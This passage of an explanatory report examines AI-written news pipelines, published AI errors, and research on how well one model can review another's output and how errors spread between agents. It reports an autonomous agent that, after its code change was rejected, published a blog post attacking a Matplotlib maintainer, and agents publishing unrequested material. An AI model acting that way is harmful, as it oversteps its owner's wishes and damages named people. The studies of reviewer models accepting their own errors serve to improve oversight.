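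NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tries to count the sites that run such pipelines without disclosing it. Its list grew from 49 sites in May 2023 to 2,089, in 16 languages, by October 2025. A site is listed if it meets four conditions: AI produces a substantial part of its content, there is strong evidence that nobody properly supervises that content, an ordinary reader could think human journalists wrote it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. The second condition is the hardest to establish from outside. NewsGuard's analysts have often relied on chatbot error messages published in a site's articles, since anyone who had read the articles would have removed them.

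That method finds careless operators. A site with a simple filter for such messages leaves less evidence, and newer models produce fewer of them, so the true number is probably higher than NewsGuard's. The count also doesn't measure audience, and two thousand sites with a handful of visitors each would matter less than one false story on a site that millions trust. NewsGuard's 2,089 and the 30 in J·Index are counts of different populations, because NewsGuard's conditions exclude any outlet that discloses what it does.

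### Errors that reached the public

Some of the best-known failures happened at companies with many editors. In late 2024 Apple began using AI to summarize groups of notifications on iPhones. One summary, under the BBC's name, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Another, under the New York Times's name, said that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. A third said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship before he had played the final, which he later won.

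The BBC's journalists had approved the original alerts, but Apple's software then summarized them on the reader's phone, where neither the BBC nor Apple could read the summaries first. Any check would also have had to run on the phone, comparing each summary with the original alerts and showing the originals if the two disagreed. The false summaries harmed both readers and publishers, whose names appeared above statements they had never made. The BBC complained in December 2024. Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were summaries, then suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

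In December 2025, the Washington Post added AI-generated podcasts to its app, tailored to each listener's interests. One language model turned the paper's articles into a script, a second checked the script for accuracy, and synthetic voices read it out. Within two days, staff reported mispronunciations, invented or misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Semafor then revealed that in three rounds of internal testing before the launch, between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed to meet the Post's standard for publication.

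Those tests were an advisory check on the whole product. They correctly identified the problem, but the Post still released the podcasts as an experimental feature that it would improve in use. An invented quotation misrepresents what a real person said, so this approach is harder to justify here than for a new recommendation tool, where it can be reasonable because a poor suggestion does the user little harm. Personalisation also made errors harder to find and correct, since two subscribers might hear different episodes and no editor could listen to all of them. The source articles had been through the paper's ordinary editing and were sound, so the pipeline introduced the errors. The Post kept the feature running after the criticism and said it would continue to work on it.

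A small tour company published a blog post without reading it first, and the post recommended the Weldborough Hot Springs in the forests of north-eastern Tasmania. Weldborough is a real hamlet, but it has no hot springs. Travellers went looking for them, and in January 2026 the owner of the hamlet's hotel told reporters that she was taking several calls a day about the springs and meeting disappointed visitors at the door.

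The tour company took the post down and said that its AI had "messed up completely". Its owner said that he had handed the marketing to an outside firm that used AI. He usually reviewed the posts, but this one had gone up while he was abroad. The human check depended on one man, and the pipeline published without it when he was unavailable. Checking a map or the state's tourist listings would have raised doubts at once. Comparing the post with other web pages might not have, because travel sites copy one another and a false attraction can soon seem to have several sources.

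### Agents that published what nobody asked for

An agent with its own account can also publish something that no person requested. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project had reserved such simple tasks for people learning to contribute. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post attacking him by name. In the post, it accused him of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity.

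The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a person's behalf over long periods. It had permission to write to its own blog and could publish a post as soon as it had written it. A fact-checker would have been of limited use, because Shambaugh really had rejected the change and the damage came from the motives that the post ascribed to him. A rule requiring the owner's approval for posts about named private people would have stopped it, provided that the rule was enforced on the account and not only written in the agent's instructions.

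Shambaugh answered publicly, and the agent posted an apology. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and said he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. But he had given the agent a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down, and he supervised it very lightly. If that account is accurate, he made a quarrel more likely but did not choose the target. Most of the evidence for it is his own word, and he had good reason to deny writing the post.

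Ars Technica, an American technology site with human editors, then made its own error in covering the attack. Its article included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and apologised. Asking Shambaugh to confirm the quotations, or searching for them in his blog post, would have caught the error in minutes.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with its own agents. The Hugging Face attack that RuntimeWire reported involved more than 1,200 OpenAI agents, according to Kahn. In September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed what became known as the "wiki incident", in which agents published material that nobody had asked for. OpenAI has less excuse for inattention than an individual hobbyist, because it builds the models and employs people to monitor them.

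### How autonomous were the agents on Moltbook?

Readers can't credit or blame an agent for a post unless they know that no person prompted it. The best-studied case is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and issuing manifestos against humanity. The site's security was so poor that people could post under any agent's name, though many commentators took the posts as machines acting on their own. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

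In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate what agents did on their own from what their owners told them to do. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An owner can tell an agent to post at any time, which breaks this rhythm. For each of 7,807 authors with at least three posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that posts four times at 12-minute intervals and then waits 15.4 hours also averages four hours between posts, but scores well above 1.

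Li classed the 26.5% of authors who scored below 0.5 as leaning autonomous and the 36.8% who scored above 1 as leaning human-prompted. The rest were unclear. Li then traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify.

This is a good reason to distrust the headlines, which would be justified only if there were at least one clear case of an agent starting something by itself. It supports Li's broader conclusion, that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories, less strongly, because only three of the six accounts showed the human pattern. The result could also quite easily be due to chance. If four authors were drawn at random from all those Li classified, there would be about a 29% chance that none of them looked autonomous (0.735⁴).

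The timing measure can also misclassify agents. An agent that wakes on schedule may decide not to post, which makes the gaps between its posts uneven without any human involvement. If it posts on a random fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its long-run score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.71 and count as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the time, so the method probably misses many autonomous agents. The human category is more reliable because skipping alone never pushes the long-run score above 1, but an agent that publishes several posts each time it wakes could score above 1 with nobody prompting it.

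Li also checked the timing measure against owners' Twitter accounts and the content of posts. Among authors with the most irregular timing, 28.5% belonged to owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers, compared with 18.3% among the most regular. The most irregular authors' posts also contained more promotional and task-like language. These differences were in the expected direction but small. The correlation between timing and content was 0.17, so timing accounts for about 3% of the variation in the content scores.

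The security failure allowed a better test because it took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it returned. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that the irregular accounts had attentive owners. However, any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, which raises its irregularity score unless the calculation leaves that gap out. An owner who quickly reconnects an agent may also then leave it running without directing what it posts.

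Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of all the comments on the site, roughly 130,000, coordinating with gaps of about 12 seconds. Somebody almost certainly set the accounts up to flood the site, even though no person typed the comments one by one. Similarly, Salmeri's news software publishes every morning without him, but he chose its subjects and rules.

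## How well can one model check another's work?

In a pipeline without human review, only the reviewing model checks an article before publication. Its usefulness depends on how many errors it catches and whether it tends to miss the same ones as the model that wrote the draft.

### What a model reviewer does

A model reviewer receives a draft, a list of criteria and, in better designs, the material the draft is based on. It returns a verdict or a score, and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set of criteria for answers to medical questions. Its judges rated each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and the overall score was the average of the five ratings.

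Some criteria are much harder to check than others. Suppose a draft reports that a town council approved $4 million for a new library. A reviewing model can find a clumsy sentence or a loaded adjective from the draft alone. To check that the draft agrees with its source, the model also needs the council's minutes, and it should reject the draft if they record a discussion but no vote. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence beyond the minutes, because they may contain errors, as Tucson Daily Brief's transcripts do when names are mangled.

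Comparing a draft with its source still takes judgment, as Redazione Zero's misread fact-check showed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common mistakes by leading models: treating partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, and adding requirements nobody set. A reviewer that accepts partial evidence might accept the word "approved" in a draft because the minutes mention the council, the library and the $4 million. A reviewer that adds requirements might reject a correct draft because it doesn't list how each councillor voted.

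Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. When Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight. The longer answers may have been more complete, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong. But if an agent keeps revising a draft until it passes, padding might be enough to get it through.

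### One hundred drafts

Suppose a pipeline produces 100 drafts, 10 of which contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. It blocks eight, and the site publishes the other two. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the 90 sound drafts, it blocks nine more, so more than half of the 17 blocked drafts had no serious error.

A second reviewer with the same 80% rate would catch 80% of the two remaining bad drafts if its mistakes were independent of the original reviewer's, and 0.4 would get through on average. But one language model has already missed those two drafts, so another may well miss them too. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of them, 1.4 get through on average.

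Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both cases. The probability that two reviewers both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each reviewer accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20%, this simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Independent reviewers have a correlation of zero, and the 30% case corresponds to 0.625.

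Measured correlations fall between those values. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, though that figure covers all mistakes, including rejecting a sound claim.

| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Share of the original reviewer's misses that the added one catches | Bad drafts published per 100 |
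|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 60% | 0.8 |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 49% | 1.0 |
| 0.625 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 0% | 2.0 |

At the measured correlations, a second reviewer still removes about half or more of the remaining errors. That is worthwhile for a few cents, but it is only about three-fifths to three-quarters of the reduction an operator would expect from multiplying the error rates.

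The 80% catch rate may be too high. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 AI-written pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors in total. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors. At that rate, a site would publish more than four of its ten bad drafts after two reviews. The rate for false statements in news could be higher, because some of the planted errors were missing features and Song matched findings to errors by location and keywords, which may have undercounted correct findings. Song also cites a 2024 test by Doddapaneni and colleagues, in which five evaluator models reviewed 2,400 deliberately altered answers and, on average, missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

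### Why two models miss the same error

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

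Some of that agreement may be harmless, because two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error when the official answer is wrong. These cases would distort the figures most for the best models, which make few real mistakes, but they probably can't explain the whole gap between 60% and 33%.

Kim and colleagues then used each company's most accurate model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was incorrect. A reviewer that checks an article from memory has the same weakness. It will pass a false statement if its memory contains the same error, and it may block a true statement that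 its memory lacks.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that err as they do. Accurate models agree often just by being right, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

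Nine models acting as judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Much of this was deserved, because the models most like a good judge also tend to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

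The same paper compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A more capable reviewer catches more errors overall, but the errors it misses are more likely to be ones that other capable models also miss.

Larger panels do not solve the problem of models making the same mistakes. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a reviewer does when it compares a claim with a source. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel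 did 6.5 points worse than its best member because weaker judges that made similar mistakes outvoted it.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and about 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Even so, an editor who saw all nine judges pass an item would probably expect a much lower error rate.

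Newer models' errors may overlap less than these results suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of work done by AI agents. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. If these percentages are shared errors as a proportion of all errors by either model, and both models err equally often, one would repeat roughly 30% of the other's mistakes. In the example, about 0.6 bad drafts would then get through. This is compatible with the finding that capable models make similar mistakes, because the tasks were different. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers for models to share, whereas a long list of requirements gives them many separate chances to be too strict or too lenient.

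### When a model reviews its own writing

Using one model for every step is the simplest design, but the model then reviews its own draft and tends to be lenient. Ansari and colleagues tested this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without being told which model wrote which answer.

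The researchers compared where each model ranked its own answer with where the other seven ranked it, because a model that writes the best answers is right to rank them highly. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did, out of a possible seven. All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not yet finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment measures favouritism relative to other models' rankings, not how often the favoured answers were wrong.

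Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the authors' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on another sample. The models evidently weren't relying on names, so hiding them doesn't remove the bias.

Familiar wording is a more likely reason that models favor answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models judge pairs of answers. Judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Their own family's text was also easier for them to predict, and they assigned each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, which suggests that judges partly mistake familiarity for quality, though a correlation can't prove it.

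A model that prefers its own writing in rankings may not be more lenient toward it when passing or failing one draft at a time. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this more directly, using questions about medical images. Six models judged 20,394 wrong answers, some their own and some written by the others. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. This is a good reason not to let a model approve articles it wrote, which could happen at RCTV if its Editor-in-Chief Agent runs on the same model as the writer.

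When a pipeline asks a model to choose the better of two drafts, the order of the drafts can also affect its choice. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the model judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. Running each comparison in both orders and treating a reversal as a tie removes most of this effect, but doubles the number of comparisons.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses self-review on a very large scale. Grok, the company's language model, writes the articles, and the launch version labelled them as fact-checked by Grok. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

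*What did Elon change?*, a paper by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compared almost all of Grokipedia with English Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia's launch. Much of the text was highly derivative of Wikipedia, but the citations were very different. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which promotes conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. Wikipedia naturally does well by its own rules, but Grokipedia also had more low-quality sources when judged by outside scholars' ratings. Taha Yasseri's *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* found that Grokipedia's articles were longer and had fewer references per word.

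Neither paper includes a claim-by-claim check of the articles, so neither gives an error rate. A citation to Infowars may be legitimate in an article about Infowars. But source quality is relatively easy for software to check, and dozens of links to a neo-Nazi forum suggest that the site had no effective rule about sources at launch. Grok has changed since then, so the results may be different now.

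The edit process is better than self-review alone because readers can supply evidence that Grok did not have when it wrote the article. But Grok still decides complaints about its own work, and the medical-image experiment suggests that a model is unusually likely to accept its own errors. A reader's correct objection would be more likely to succeed if a person or another company's model judged it.

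### How high to set the threshold

The Croatian site Moj Kraj draws on over 2,000 sources to cover more than 124 localities, according to Abu-Fadel. Only 20 to 30 of its roughly 100 daily drafts pass. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, has been strict, but that may not have solved the problem of errors.

Strictness lowers the error rate only if the score is related to accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and 25 pass. If the score measures only neutrality and other qualities unrelated to accuracy, about 2.5 of the 25 will be bad, the same 10% error rate as publishing everything. If the score lets through just 5% of the bad drafts, an average of 0.5 of the 25 will be bad, an error rate of 2%. Moj Kraj's pass rate is consistent with both error rates. A less strict reviewer that catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones would publish 83 articles,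 two of them bad, for an error rate of about 2.4%.

If 90 of the 100 daily drafts are sound and no more than 30 pass, the strict threshold in Jauk's system rejects at least 60 sound drafts a day. Many may be dull or repetitive, and readers may not miss those. But in a village that no other outlet covers, a rejected notice about a water shutoff may have been the only report. A site that sorts its stories by risk could set a lower threshold for such notices.

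The right threshold also depends on which model does the scoring. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4 was a strict checker of coding work, often treating optional conditions as mandatory. A draft therefore has to be better to score 8 out of 10 from a strict model than from a lenient one. An operator who switches to a new reviewer should rescore a batch of old drafts before relying on the old threshold, because the same threshold may now pass more or fewer drafts than intended.

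### What improves model review

The case for model review is strong, even with correlated errors. A model can compare every sentence of every draft with its sources, doesn't get tired, and costs far less than an editor, who will also miss some errors. In the original example, model review cut the number of bad articles from ten to two.

Using a reviewer from a different model family, a common recommendation, has had mixed results. Song found that one review by the writing model plus one by another company's model caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the writing model reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

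Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing model families. They trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

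The formula shows why the reviewers' accuracy matters more than the correlation between them. In the 100-draft example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the expected number of published errors from 0.98 to 0.82. Raising both reviewers' catch rates from 80% to 90% would lower it to 0.42, with the correlation still at 0.36.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on finding the right place to click on a computer screen, and found that checking with a different model helped much more than running the same model again. A second attempt by the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors, so disagreement between the attempts would have revealed only 17% to 36% of them. The 30% catch rate in the 100-draft example is therefore realistic for a model that runs twice. When the models could zoom in, a second attempt by the same model caught 40% to 50% of the remaining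 errors, while a different model caught 68% to 78%. This task is very different from fact-checking, but the results are a clear reason not to count a repeat run as an independent check.

Access to sources should help because the reviewer no longer has to know the answer. The judges in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues worked from memory, so those results probably overstate the errors a reviewer with good documents would make. However, sources don't make the errors independent. In Kohli's test, the judges had both sentences in front of them and needed no outside facts, yet they made many of the same mistakes.

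Operators can also check whether the reviewer contradicts itself. For example, they can ask it separately whether the minutes support "the council approved the money" and "the council did not approve the money". A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one, so operators can detect the error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this method on models' text answers. After they corrected for a tendency to say yes, it exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared. The method can't catch a model that confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

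Fixed rules avoid the problem of shared beliefs because they do not rely on a model's judgment. RunAgentRun's grounding gate, for example, is a validator that blocks claims with no source. Similar code could check that each link works, that a quotation appears word for word in the cited page, or that the source is not on a list of banned sites. A list that included Stormfront would have kept it out of Grokipedia's references.

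RunAgentRun reports that five things broke in its first day and that each fix became a permanent safeguard, but it has not published how many errors its validator catches or misses. Such rules are reliable only for what they test. A rule that requires a source for the library story would pass the false claim that the council approved the money, because the draft links to real minutes that mention the $4 million. Someone still has to judge whether the minutes support the word "approved".

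An operator can test a particular combination of models by planting known errors in old drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models against verified answers. The test needs to be fairly large. If the reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%. In the 100-draft example, the pipeline would publish roughly three bad articles at the lower rate and one at the higher rate.

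## What happens to errors as text passes from model to model?

A story may pass from a research agent to a writer, a reviewer, a headline writer and a newsletter agent. If each of the five steps preserves 98% of the claims it receives, about 90% arrive intact (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). An article with 30 claims would then have about three damaged claims on average, and about one article in 20 would reach readers undamaged.

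The calculation assumes that no step repairs anything and that one damaged claim doesn't damage others. Both assumptions are often wrong. If each step also restored a fifth of the damaged claims it received, 93.5% would be intact after five steps, and the share would level off at about 91% in longer chains. But a writer can also turn one wrong figure into a percentage change, an explanation and a headline, so that one damaged claim becomes four. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes an apparent correction in which an agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

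### Drift under repeated rewriting

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times (*LLM as a Broken Telephone*, 2025). After each round, another model split the new version into single facts and counted how many the original supported.

One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

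The speed of the drift depended heavily on the language. Llama 3.1 lost facts from news articles more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When the chain used four languages and two models, the original supported only about 5% of the facts in the text after ten rounds, or 50 translations. Plain rephrasing in English also caused drift.

A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or alter anything, helped limit errors. So did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. The experiment is better evidence of how errors accumulate than of how many to expect in a news pipeline, because it translated text 50 times, which no newsroom does, and used models with only seven to nine billion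 parameters, much weaker than those a pipeline would use today.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a task closer to newsroom work. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed the story 100 times, each time instructed to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived.

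Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps, at about 5% a step, and after that the text hardly changed. Short pipelines therefore fall within the steps where loss is fastest. The city's name survived in every chain, but the council's 6–3 vote survived in only 30%, and hedges had a half-life of one step. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader restored almost none of what was lost.

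Some of this is ordinary editing, since the model was invited to shorten the story, which shrank to about 50 words. Shortening becomes a problem when the reader can't tell that anything is missing. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's follow-up tests, people rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

### How a hedged claim becomes a flat one

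An agent can easily drop cautious wording from the previous agent's text because it receives the text without the reasons for that wording.

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Early tests suggest that the old landfill may be leaking into the creek, but the laboratory has not ruled out a contaminated sample. | |
| Research note | Tests suggest that the old landfill may be leaking into the creek. | The reason for caution |
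| Article | Tests show that the old landfill is leaking into the creek. | The caution |
| Headline | Landfill pollutes creek | The tests |

No step looks like a serious mistake. The research agent kept the word "may" but dropped the problem with the sample. The writing agent never received the laboratory's message, so it treated "may" as padding. A reviewer that compares the headline with the article will pass it, and only a comparison with the original source would reveal the error.

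*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss in other kinds of handoff. When an agent fills in a database field, for example, the next agent receives a value but no sign that the first agent was unsure of it.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. Most of the five models tested raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In sentences from radiology reports, the effect grew with repetition. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

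Asking models to write in a news style made the errors worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, it changed the certainty of 75% of them. Real news reports on the same findings changed 24%, though their writers worked under different conditions. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model, still changed 56%.

These rates come from another model's judgments, which matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, but people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. The rates were lower for longer texts, at 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts.

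Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The tentative versions became more confident and the overconfident ones less so, until all ten had a confidence level near 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 10. Repeated relaying may therefore do less to exaggerate claims than to make them all sound equally likely. That is still a serious fault in a news article, because readers can no longer tell speculation from established fact.

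Prompts help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of altered news sentences fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. Removing randomness from the models' output, which had reduced factual drift in the translation experiment, made changes in certainty more common.

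A pipeline could preserve caveats better by storing them separately from the text. The record for the landfill claim could have a required field for its status ("preliminary") and another for the reason ("possible contaminated sample"). Every later agent would receive these fields along with the text, and the final check could compare the headline with them.

### When later steps build on the mistake

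In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent received only the text from the one before it. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the researcher's figures and followed them to the final report.

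In one example, a false figure puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when it was really $63.1 billion. The analyst model calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, and the writer model attributes the rise to supply chains. The reviewer model has no filings to check the figure against, so it approves the paragraph, which is well written and internally consistent.

Errors became harder to spot as the text passed between agents. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 51% in the final reports. Without any checks, 61% of the errors survived to the end; the agents dropped or corrected the rest themselves. An automatic comparison with the correct figures lowered survival to 58% when run only at the end, and to 16% when run after every agent.

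Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their results exaggerate the point, because the final check could only detect errors, whereas the earlier checks also passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that blocked faulty reports would have prevented much more harm. There is better evidence for checking early: the comparison right after the researcher's step caught 75% of the errors, and all the comparisons together caught 77%. If a pipeline can have only one extra check, it should probably go there, before any agent has calculated or explained anything.

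Even when the checks caught a wrong number early, about a third of the time the next agent left it out without putting in the right one. Financial figures are also unusually easy to check, because software can match a number exactly but can't do the same with a misleading emphasis.

A reviewer that has the evidence can still adopt the writer's mistake. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and the evidence needed to answer it, with and without another model's answer. Of 2,667 answers that the receiving models could get right alone, the other model's message overturned 297, or 11%. In one combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these reversals, and in 77 the receiving model had switched to the sender's wrong answer.

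Correct messages also helped a lot. Removing them lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points in the three tasks where the researchers tried it. But the receiving model couldn't reliably tell correct messages from incorrect ones. Neither labelling the message as unverified nor telling the model to prioritise the evidence made a clear difference. Having the model answer before it saw the message didn't help either, because it changed its answer once the message arrived. An operator could get around this by having the reviewer extract the main facts from the sources before it receives the draft, and then using ordinary code to compare that list with the draft, so that the reviewer can't revise its list.

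In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single error through six common frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent relied on it, including some whose job was to review the others' work. Agents tend to treat their instructions as authoritative, so an ordinary mistake in a draft would probably not spread as far.

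The researchers modelled the spread in much the same way as epidemiologists model a disease. If each agent that repeats an error has a probability β of passing it to a colleague, a colleague who hears it from k agents adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

In teams where all the agents talked to one another, one agent repeating the error had an estimated 37% chance of persuading a colleague (best-fitting β = 0.37). Three agents repeating it would have a 75% chance, even if all three had got it from the same place. In chains, the estimated chance for one agent was 92% (β = 0.92), and agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it.

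How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In teams with a coordinator and several workers, an error from the coordinator reached every agent, while an error from a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. So in a newsroom pipeline, the assignment editor's brief deserves more checking than any single reporter's notes.

### Does the arrangement of agents matter?

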